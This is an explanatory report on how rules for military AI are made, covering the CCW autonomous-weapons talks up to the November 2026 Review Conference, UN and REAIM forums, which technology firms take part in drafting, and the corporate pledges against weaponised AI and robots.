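# Why technology firms join or stay out of setting rules for military AI

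## Where rules for military AI are made

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan supplies, find targets and, in some weapons, to attack without a further human decision. Governments have been discussing limits on such weapons at the United Nations (UN) since 2014, and they have also discussed military AI more broadly since about 2023. Norm-setting, the making of shared rules of conduct, takes place in a UN weapons convention, the UN General Assembly, a series of summits, the purchasing rules of defence ministries and technical standards bodies. A treaty binds the states that join it, but a declaration, guideline or technical standard binds nobody until a law or contract incorporates it.

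### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN documents call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS; campaigners and newspapers prefer "killer robots". States have never agreed on a definition. The closest thing to one is in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who work on the subject at the UN. It describes such a weapon as a system that combines one or more weapons with other technology and can identify, select and engage a target on its own. The draft was provisional, because the experts treated no part of it as agreed until they had agreed on the whole.

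Much of the disagreement over the draft concerned the words "lethal" and "identify", according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on "lethal", because it appears in the experts' mandate. Most states wanted it removed because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and a rule about lethal systems might leave a loophole for those that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted "identify" included alongside "select" and "engage", because they feared that looser wording would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it,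 and that the extra word could narrow the scope too far. Bruun and colleagues attribute both disputes to the states' interests in which weapons a future instrument would not cover.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends a target or a course of action, and a person then decides whether to attack. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Because a human makes the final choice, a system used in this way falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, however much the human relies on it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer with a few seconds to approve each recommendation may add little to the machine's output. Many participants at the UN meeting that Klare covers worried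 that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement. The distinction still has practical effects, because different forums deal with the two kinds of system.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1981. The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, so new rules could become a sixth. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

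The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a standing body, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), has led the work since 2017. Despite its name, it is made up of state delegations, and it produces negotiated text, not a technical study. The GGE reports to the parties, whose largest meetings are the review conferences, held about every five years.

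For 2024 to 2026, the parties told the GGE to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Under the mandate, which a Dutch ambassador read out in a speech published by the Government of the Netherlands, the group also had to bring in legal, military and technological expertise. In 2025 the group met for ten days and worked through the rolling text, a draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept updating.

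The GGE has agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has grown for a two-tier scheme that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and restrict the rest, though states disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

States also disagree about what the law already requires. Most endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that IHL implicitly requires such control, while the United States considers it useful guidance for complying with the law but not a legal requirement. Bruun and colleagues report both positions. The difference explains why states that accept the same words can still disagree about a treaty, which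 would write down an existing duty under the first view but create a new one under the second.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a UN transcript, but states did not agree on what the report was for. In another UN transcript, Turkey said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

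### The November 2026 Review Conference

The decision then passed to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The parties gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. JURIST, a legal news service that links to the draft final document, reports that the parties postponed that choice until the drafting is done. Reuters, in a story published by The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), also reported that the agreement left the question open, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the resulting regulations could be binding or optional.

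*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the wording came about. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, then a "protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the text on the screen at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

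Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand and three EU members (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) led the call for a binding protocol, which some states wanted within a year. Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons, and its objection to the agenda on the first day forced much of the conference into informal sessions. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, describes two positions between these. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Russia was the most obstructive state, but some of the others that resisted are close allies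 of states that wanted a treaty.

The size of that camp depends on what counts as support. Reuters put it at around 100 countries. Stop Killer Robots gives a figure of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a looser test.

Accounts of the result differ more in tone than in substance. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) follows the Guardian in calling it a collapse. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release that appears in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The attempt to open treaty negotiations failed, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate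 negotiation mandate". But the parties told the GGE for the first time to draft an instrument and not just elements of one, which is a small but real advance on the 2023 mandate.

The consensus rule still applies, so any party can block agreement again in 2028. States that want a treaty could go to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). In 2025 most of them still thought the CCW was the right place. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but the states that blocked one in Geneva would probably not sign it.

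### The General Assembly and the REAIM summits

Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on military AI do not bind states. The Assembly has passed three resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. It has also opened a separate track on other military AI, including decision-support systems.

The UN General Assembly's track on military AI began in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, which asked the secretary-general to collect views on the subject. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons earlier that year. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that states have less developed positions on military AI, or less capacity to address it. The secretary-general's report of June 2025 recommended a dedicated process. In December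 2025 the Assembly passed resolution 80/58, which convened three days of informal exchanges, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those voting against.

The exchange, the first UN gathering of its kind, took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States stayed away. Participants discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. They reached no consensus on any option, and Russia opposed all binding measures, but Klare found broad agreement that more consultations would be useful. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) suggest that the meeting could be the start of a single forum for military AI and related issues, but they expect the patchwork of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to hinder it.

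One of those initiatives is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. States lead the summits, but companies, academics and civil society also take part. They have taken place in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026), and each has produced a non-binding document. The latest, Pathways to Action, says that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. It also calls for risk assessments before deployment, audit trails and closer links with industry.

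Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented in A Coruña endorsed the document, and that neither the United States nor China was among them. The document creates no legal duties, so the fear of being bound, which explains much of the deadlock in the CCW, can hardly be the only reason so few states endorsed it. Supporters of rules also disagree about what the rules should be. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, told the summit that requiring a human to always trigger the weapon is an outdated principle that no longer holds even for conventional weapons.

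### Procurement rules and technical standards

A government can also regulate military AI through what it buys. A defence ministry can make testing, documentation or a legal review a condition of purchase, and reject a product that fails. These conditions bind the supplier directly and do not require 128 states to agree, but they cover only one country's purchases, and the next government can change them. The Pathways to Action encourage states to write testing and validation requirements into procurement, and to limit each system to the uses for which it has been tested. A contract can also loosen the limits on a product, for instance by letting the military use it for "all lawful purposes".

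Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE publish technical specifications on matters like risk management and terminology. Volunteers and delegates from industry, universities and government do most of the drafting. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. If a defence ministry wants "robust testing", a standard is one place to spell out what that means.

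### Why companies matter

For much of the twentieth century, a government negotiating over a weapon could expect to find most of the relevant knowledge in its own laboratories and armed forces, or with contractors who built to its specifications. But companies develop general-purpose AI for commercial customers, and militaries adapt it afterwards. Ermert's list of systems that armed forces already use includes NATO's version of Maven, which comes from the US software firm Palantir, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model built on Llama, the model family of the US company Meta. Palantir routinely sells to armed forces, but anyone can download Llama, so Meta need not be involved in a military project that uses it.

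States still control markets, export licences and defence budgets, and they can legislate. But Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the companies building the most capable models have growing control over the expertise, infrastructure and technical choices that regulators depend on. He is writing about AI governance in general, and the point applies unevenly to weapons. A military knows far more than a software firm about how it chooses targets and what happens when an attack goes wrong, while the firm is likely to know more about how a model was trained, where it fails in testing and how its behaviour changes between versions.

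Negotiators need to know how predictable an AI system is, because that partly determines whether a person can exercise "context-appropriate" control over it. They also need to know how it fails, because a duty to test achieves little if the tests miss those failures. The UN's new scientific panel on AI does not provide this information, since its mandate covers only non-military uses. Delegations therefore depend on their own specialists, outside researchers and what companies choose to tell them to learn what happens inside a commercial model.

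## What counts as taking part, and who does

A firm takes part in norm-setting for military AI when it contributes knowledge, draft text, money or staff time to a process meant to produce shared rules. Defining participation by what a firm does is more practical than defining it by influence or motive, which are both hard to observe from outside. A company can influence the rules without attending talks in Geneva, and attending doesn't guarantee influence.

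### What a firm does when it takes part

A firm can take part most directly through a seat on a state's delegation, because only the parties to the CCW make decisions there and some meetings on the draft text are closed to everyone else. It can also attend as an observer, or an employee can join the delegation of another observer, such as a campaign group. Firms can also submit written views, fund or help run a forum, draft voluntary guidelines, attend closed meetings about the rules, and advise their own government on the position it should take.

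These activities differ in how substantial and how visible they are. An employee who only listens at a conference takes part much less than one who drafts a paragraph on testing that ends up in a guideline. A working paper carries its sender's name, while advice to a ministry usually leaves no public record.

Even attendance can be hard to attribute. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation List* (2015) names some 40 people whom the campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), took to that year's CCW expert meeting. One is Ryan Gariepy, a co-founder of the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics. The list puts him under the campaign's own name and gives no employer, so it is unclear whether he attended for the company or for himself. A search of the list for company names would miss that someone from industry attended.

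Participation overlaps with lobbying. A firm is lobbying when it asks officials for a larger drone budget or an easier export licence, or when it privately presses a minister to oppose a treaty. Advice to a government differs mainly in that the government has invited it. A foreign ministry preparing for the GGE may ask companies whether a proposed duty to test is workable, and a firm that replies is contributing to the negotiation. But the firm may say much the same thing in both settings, out of the same interest, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it was lobbying or advising. Taking part does not prove good faith, because a company can join a drafting group to weaken the draft.

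Selling is easier to distinguish from setting shared rules. A contract sets conditions between a supplier and one customer, and a usage policy is a firm's rule for its own product. Neither is a shared rule, and nor is a pledge, even if the wording concerns autonomous weapons. The wording becomes part of norm-setting when, for example, a ministry adopts it for all its suppliers or the firm proposes it to a forum as a model for others.

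### Refusal, indifference and exclusion

A list of participants does not show why a firm is absent. Some firms refuse, meaning that they have a real opportunity to take part and turn it down. Indifferent firms have the opportunity but give it little thought, perhaps because they sell nothing to armed forces or see little point in a non-binding text. Some firms are never invited, and others want to attend, but the rules or the host keep them out.

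Refusal, exclusion and indifference each require different evidence. To show that a company refused, a researcher needs a record of the invitation and the answer, and organisers seldom publish either. Exclusion is easier to trace because someone has to apply a rule or turn the company away. Indifference leaves almost no trace, and outsiders can usually only infer it. A company's absence therefore cannot by itself show that it refused to engage. The explanation may also vary by forum. The same firm might ignore the CCW, attend a REAIM summit and miss a closed workshop that it would have joined if invited.

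Whether someone is invited to speak depends partly on whether anyone thinks of them. Before the 2015 expert meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) compiled a list of women whom states might propose as speakers. The first name under "Technical" was Andra Keay, managing director of Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry group that promotes the commercial use of robots. The campaign sought a ban but still recommended the head of a trade association to governments, so campaigners and industry are not always opponents. The list also suggests that some governments needed help finding technical speakers.

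### Who may enter the room

The parties to the CCW attend its meetings by right, and others attend as observers. The observers include states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The UN's participant lists have headings for these groups, and for universities or "other entities", but none for companies. To attend, a firm would have to fit under one of the existing headings or persuade a state to put one of the firm's employees on its delegation. Companies aren't banned, but the lack of a heading means that nobody expects them to attend in their own right.

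Observers have found it harder to take part in recent years. In June 2024 the GGE's chair consulted them separately from states, whereas earlier consultations had included both. *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (Varella, 2024) records that the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and the British NGO Article 36 all pointed out the change.

A sharper dispute followed that November, at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. Russia blocked the adoption of the rules of procedure, and the states lost much of a day before agreeing to continue informally. The organisers then cut the livestream before substantive discussion began, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). Civil society groups kept their places in the room on the second and third days, but the chair afterwards held a meeting on the rolling text only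 for the parties. Stop Killer Robots also complained that some states use the rules to restrict observers to certain parts of a meeting and to decide in advance what their statements may cover.

Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, describes the same tactics at past CCW meetings: refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers and insisting on informal sessions. Both organisations are observers and have a stake in the matter, but the events they describe are specific enough to check.

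The chair continued to consult observers, and on 28 January 2026 he took them through the latest changes to the rolling text in an online meeting. According to Acheson's account, some participants made technical comments. Some warned that AI systems are continually updated, so each modification should come with new training and technical support, and others questioned the language on machine learning. A supplier would know a great deal about both subjects. But by then the chair was urging delegations to stop raising new ideas and look for compromises, which left little room for a newcomer with a technical objection.

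Much of the Review Conference in November 2026 also took place in informal sessions. These can be open to observers, as the 2024 meeting showed, but access depends more on what states will tolerate on the day. None of these disputes was about companies, but they still affect a company's decision, because a firm has less reason to send an engineer to Geneva for a week if the engineer may be shut out of some sessions.

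Other forums are easier to enter. Companies already attend the REAIM summits. The General Assembly's consultations in New York on autonomous weapons, made possible by a resolution in late 2024, are open to observers and to states outside the CCW.

### Companies on the participant lists

A simple way to measure industry participation is to count the people on the UN's lists of participants whose stated affiliation is a commercial company or a trade association, under any heading, including state delegations. This excludes people listed under universities, public research institutes and military colleges. It also excludes anyone whose link to a firm is known only from other sources, such as Gariepy.

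The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *List of participants* (2019) lists no one under a company or trade association for the GGE's two sessions that year. It has several hundred names, about 60 of them in the delegation of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

A few entries are borderline. Poland's delegation included three people from PIAP, a research institute that also builds robots for police and armed forces. Jason Scholz attended as chief executive of the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence CRC, an Australian centre that links defence companies with universities, which the UN listed among the NGOs. Lawrence Lewis came from CNA, an American non-profit research organisation that works for the US Navy. A looser count would add these five people, still very few for a list of that length.

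States brought their own technical staff. The United Kingdom sent scientific advisers from its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Sweden sent three people from its defence research agency, and India sent a scientist from the government body that develops its weapons. Two members of the Russian delegation came from the ministry for industry and trade. China's five-person delegation included an official from the state administration that oversees the defence industry. These officials may well have talked to companies before they travelled, but a list of names would not show whether they did.

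The participant list available for 2025 comes from a different body, the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, held that November (UNODA, 2025). No company or trade association appears among the delegations from Malta to Venezuela or among the observers, who included six NGOs and one bachelor's student from the University of Geneva. The annual meeting deals with the whole convention, so a firm interested in autonomous weapons would have less reason to go. The count cannot show a trend without the GGE's own 2025 list, which would be the proper match for the 2019 one. By late November 2026 UNODA had posted no list for that year's GGE sessions.

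The written record is more complete. UNODA's page for the GGE's 2025 sessions lists nine numbered working papers, all from states or the chair. Its 2026 page lists five, from Egypt, Turkey, the chair, the ICRC and a body called the Human Flag Association. The association's paper shows that private associations could submit them, but no company did in either year. The two pages also list 13 side events, none with a company named as organiser, though Stop Killer Robots held one with investors in September 2026.

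Industry's work can still reach the talks through a state's paper. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a Brazilian paper on how an IEEE standard for "ethically driven" robots might help with confidence-building and with the development and use of autonomous weapons. The standard is an ontology, an agreed set of terms and the relations between them. Industry helps draft such standards, so a firm's employee could in principle shape a definition that a diplomat later reads out in Geneva. The firm would then be taking part indirectly, and may not know it.

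When states acknowledge outside help with the rolling text, they credit groups other than technology firms. In a joint paper of November 2025, more than 40 states wrote that the text had benefited from the "expert insights" of the ICRC and NGOs (UNODA, 2025).

### RAISE

Companies are easier to find in the forums around the negotiations. The best documented of these is the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and Microsoft launched in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. UNIDIR has no power to make rules. The roundtable is meant to let people from rival states and different professions discuss AI in security and defence, and to help common norms develop.

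*RAISE*, UNIDIR's web page for the roundtable, lists 26 members, six of whom hold posts in companies. Two are from Microsoft, one is from Fujitsu and one is from Hitachi America. The other two are the chief executive of Cassi AI and the head of defence at Advai, both small British AI firms. The Fujitsu and Hitachi members also have research posts elsewhere, so a stricter count would give four. The other listed members include officials of the Dutch, Kenyan and Singaporean governments, an adviser from the ICRC, and academics from China, Russia, India and Israel. Some other members have chosen not to be listed.

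Microsoft takes part in several ways under the definition above. It co-founded the forum, has two seats in it, and hosted a session with UNIDIR at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul on the roundtable's six themes, which range from data practices to the human role. Both of its listed members have job titles in "digital diplomacy", which suggests that the company sends people who deal with governments rather than people who build models. UNIDIR says that membership does not imply any particular position on security and defence. That makes it easier for a Russian academic and a Microsoft director to take part together, but it also means that a company's views cannot be inferred from its membership.

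### The framework for responsible industry behaviour

The second UNIDIR project aims to set rules for companies themselves. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) launched a framework for responsible industry behaviour at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The launch started a drafting process, although UNIDIR (2026) wrote at the time as if the guidelines already existed. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes a proposed framework that "will be" a set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines, and invites further contributors. A company that joined early could therefore expect some say in the text.

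The planned guidelines would give companies a common baseline for responsible conduct. Governments could also use them to decide what to look for when buying military AI or partnering with a supplier. The argument for involving industry is that companies make many of the important decisions, such as how to test a system and what data to use, long before a soldier sees it. Writing for UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) makes the same argument in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* and calls a shared framework vital for states.

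UNIDIR names three contributors: Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, which is not a company. Others have chosen not to be named publicly. Contributing does not imply endorsement of the guidelines or create a binding commitment, so a firm can help write them anonymously and then ignore them. UNIDIR presumably accepts this because guidelines for industry would be of little use if no firms helped write them, and firms can stay away if the terms are too demanding.

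Before the launch, UNIDIR and OHCHR held a closed roundtable with industry representatives attending the summit. It followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The discussion covered how firms see the risks and how others might misuse their systems. It also covered gaps in assurance (the work of showing that a system is safe and reliable), which firms rarely discuss in public.

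### SIPRI's dialogue and the FCAS forum

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a similar closed meeting in Stockholm on 9–10 September 2026. Defence and foreign ministry officials, academics and "industry actors" met experts from the ICRC, NATO and UNIDIR. SIPRI (2026) does not name the firms. Participants compared how states and suppliers deal with each other while a system is being designed and bought, and how far IHL comes up in those dealings. The meeting was part of a project that will advise states on how to turn their legal commitments into norms, standards and guidance for industry. The firms present were helping to prepare advice that governments may later apply to them and their competitors, so the meeting fits the definition even though participants negotiated nothing.

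Airbus, one of the main contractors for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum in 2019 to discuss the responsible use of new technologies in the project. FCAS is a French, German and Spanish project to develop a combat aircraft and accompanying drones. At the forum, engineers meet officials, lawyers and ethicists to consider how to build legal and ethical requirements into the design.

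This forum is a borderline case under the definition because it concerns a single product, and a requirement that applies only to that product is closer to a specification than to a shared rule. The forum's work becomes norm-setting to the extent that three governments adopt the results or other programmes copy them. Airbus also has more control over the agenda than it would at the UN, but its engineers can discuss an actual design, which the GGE's delegates cannot.

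### Which kinds of firm appear

The table combines the CCW records with the forums described above. It leaves out the audience at REAIM summits, where a company can attend without contributing to a text.

| Type of firm | Named participation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | None by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI | Whether they are among the unnamed contributors, or advise delegations privately |
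| Cloud providers | Microsoft, in RAISE and the UNIDIR–OHCHR framework | How much of any text comes from Microsoft |
| Defence-technology and smaller AI firms | Cassi AI and Advai, in RAISE; none by Anduril, Palantir or Helsing | Which firms attended SIPRI's dialogue |
| Arms manufacturers | Airbus, in the FCAS forum | What they tell their own defence ministries |
| Electronics groups | Fujitsu, in RAISE; Hitachi America, in RAISE and the framework | Whether their staff speak for the firm or as researchers |
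| Robot makers | A co-founder of Clearpath Robotics, in a campaign delegation in 2015 | Whether he represented the company |
| Chinese and Israeli companies | None | Whether officials or academics pass on their views |

Microsoft is the only large American technology company with a named role, and it has one in both UNIDIR projects. It employs diplomatic staff to deal with international bodies, which makes it easier to join another one. But Google and Amazon could also afford such staff, so resources alone cannot explain Microsoft's prominence.

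The frontier labs' absence matters more for the substance of the talks, because delegations have few other ways to learn how these models behave. The labs do take an interest in military rules, since they write usage policies and negotiate contract terms with defence ministries. But they have done so with individual governments, and the results bind only the parties.

Arms manufacturers may keep a low profile in Geneva because they have a better way to make their views known. A company that has supplied the same ministry for decades can explain its view of a draft rule to the officials who will negotiate it, and has little to gain from an observer's seat. This reasoning applies even more strongly to China, where state-owned groups dominate arms production and the 2019 delegation included an official from the body that supervises them. Israel's delegation that year included a defence ministry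 official who worked on arms control and defence exports. Companies in both countries therefore had a channel to the negotiations, though whether they used it is a matter of inference.

European companies take part in different ways. Airbus helps to run a forum about its own aircraft, while Advai and Cassi AI joined one that somebody else had set up. Joining ministry officials and the ICRC in a forum is an easy way for a small firm to become known, though neither company's reasons are on record.

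### Two hard cases

A firm that contributed to the UNIDIR–OHCHR framework without being named clearly takes part, because the definition depends on what a firm does, and this firm worked on a draft. But outsiders can't tell which firms did so, or whether any did, because UNIDIR's note on unlisted contributors could equally refer to academics or officials. Any count of participating companies is therefore a minimum. A frontier lab with no named role may be refusing to take part, or it may have sent comments without being named.

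Anonymity is reasonable because a firm may be willing to describe a failed test only if customers, competitors and its own employees cannot trace the account back to it. But anonymity also prevents readers of the finished guidelines from checking whether a lenient clause on testing came from a company that would have failed a stricter one. Organisers could reduce this problem without naming companies, for example by publishing how many contributed, of what type and from which countries. Neither UNIDIR nor SIPRI has given that breakdown for its closed discussions.

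The other case is a firm that supports a forum on responsible military AI while selling to a party to a conflict. Microsoft helped to found RAISE, and the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud services during the war in Gaza. Such a firm still counts as a participant, even if one might argue that it is only seeking respectability, because the definition describes conduct without approving of it. Excluding every supplier to a country at war would also remove many of the firms that know how these systems perform in use, and leave the forum to companies with less at stake and less experience to share.

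The sales do affect how others should read the firm's contribution. A supplier has an interest in which uses a guideline treats as acceptable and how much responsibility falls on the customer. If it helps run the forum, it may have even more influence over which subjects come up. UNIDIR calls RAISE "neutral, trusted and independent" and openly names Microsoft as its partner, but its page on the roundtable does not give the amount of Microsoft's financial support or explain who chooses the themes. Both facts would help a delegate decide how much weight to give the results.

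## Pledges, company rules on defence work, and their reversal

Few companies appear in the records of the UN talks, but many have made public promises about military AI or written rules for their own products. Making a promise costs less than attending a week of talks in Geneva and reaches a larger audience. Some of these promises have lasted, but companies have dropped several of the best known or added exceptions to them. How far others can rely on these promises depends largely on who can change them and who can enforce them.

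### Who can change a commitment, and who can enforce it

A pledge is a public promise by a firm or its leaders not to do something. In published principles, a firm says what it will and won't build, as Google did in its 2018 AI Principles. Firms also commit themselves through usage policies, which set limits for customers, and terms in individual contracts.

| Commitment | Whom it restrains | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
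|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The firm | The firm can withdraw at any time, though it cannot rewrite a joint text alone | Nobody formally; employees, customers and the press can object |
| Published principle | The firm | The firm alone | The firm's managers and any review committee they set up |
| Usage policy | Customers | The firm alone | The firm, by refusing or cutting off service |
| Contract term | Supplier and customer | Both together | Either party, in the last resort through a court |

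A usage policy sets rules for a firm's customers rather than for the firm. If the policy bans military use, customers need permission to use the product that way, and the firm can grant it without breaking any rule. A contract term is harder to change because the other side has to agree. But only the two parties can enforce it, and defence contracts are often confidential, so outsiders may never learn what the term was or whether the parties kept to it.

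A firm can back a pledge with a contract. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, has pledged not to arm its robots, and its terms of sale forbid buyers to use them as weapons or to intimidate people. A buyer who mounts a rifle on Spot therefore breaks a contract. The terms probably do not bind someone who buys the robot second-hand, unless the first owner passed the condition on.

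### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, hosted the earliest of the well-known letters, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). In it, AI researchers and others asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" but made no promises themselves. They had in mind armed quadcopters that search for people matching set criteria, and excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human operators choose every target. An early count reproduced by Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers, and the total later passed 34,000. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's London AI lab DeepMind, signed it.

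They signed the letter as individuals and asked governments to act, so no employer took on an obligation. A signatory could go to work for an arms manufacturer without breaching it. The letter does not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", and it does not cover components or customers. One motive the signatories gave was that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building weapons and so provoke a public backlash. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

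Two years later, founders and directors of robotics and AI companies wrote directly to the CCW. Fortune (2017) counted 116 signatories, including Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) also lists Chinese, Russian and Indian robot makers, and a former naval warfare officer who ran a drone company in Singapore, so not all the signatories had kept their distance from armed forces.

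The letter's signatories wrote that their companies were building technologies that others might turn into autonomous weapons, and that this made them feel "especially responsible". But they promised nothing about their own sales, and they implored states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", which could mean a treaty or something much weaker. The word "ban" isn't in the letter but is in the press release, as Fortune noticed, and many people probably heard the letter described as a call for a ban.

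The 2017 letter still comes closer to norm-setting than any of the others, because the signatories wrote that many of their researchers and engineers were "eager to offer technical advice" to the GGE. The coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots soon drew attention to the letter at an informal event that Germany had convened for diplomats, according to a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2017). There is much less evidence that the engineers advised the GGE. Its 2019 participant list has nobody under a company's name. Governments may have taken up the offer privately or through their own delegations, or they may never have asked for advice.

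### The 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons

In July 2018 companies went further and made a commitment about their own conduct. Those that signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. They wanted governments to adopt strong international norms and laws and, "these currently being absent", said they would hold themselves to a high standard in the meantime. States had still not agreed any such law by December 2026, so on its own terms the pledge should still apply.

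When the pledge was launched, the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced that more than 160 "AI-related companies and organizations" from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals had signed it. The list has since grown, and it includes DeepMind, Clearpath Robotics and the trade group Silicon Valley Robotics, as well as universities, the campaign group Article 36 and an order of Franciscan nuns. Google did not sign as a company, but its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, signed as an individual, as did Musk, Hassabis and many Google engineers.

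The pledge's main ambiguity is the word "support". It may or may not cover a firm that sells a navigation component to a drone manufacturer, or a cloud company that hosts a defence ministry's data. The signatories did not address resellers or set a duty to check what customers do. They also described the weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", which leaves out decision-support systems.

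This makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the pledge. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, names Google's parent Alphabet and Musk's SpaceX among the large technology companies that supply armed forces with cloud services, software and generative AI. Being named there does not mean that either company has broken the pledge, because a company can supply an army and still refuse to supply autonomous weapons. The lack of a proven breach is also weak evidence of compliance, since signatories do not have to report to anyone.

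### The 2022 letter and the armed robot dogs

The narrowest of these commitments is also the easiest to test, because it concerns a physical product that people can film. In October 2022 six robot makers published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) includes the full text. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou. Task & Purpose, a website on military affairs, pointed out that Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US military, did not sign.

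The six promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to explore technical features that might reduce the risk and, "when possible", to review what customers intended to do. Their pledge covers remotely controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, so in that respect it is wider than the 2018 pledge. But they added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defence and law enforcement. They said they were worried about a small number of people who had publicised makeshift attempts to arm commercial robots, and about the loss of public trust that might follow.

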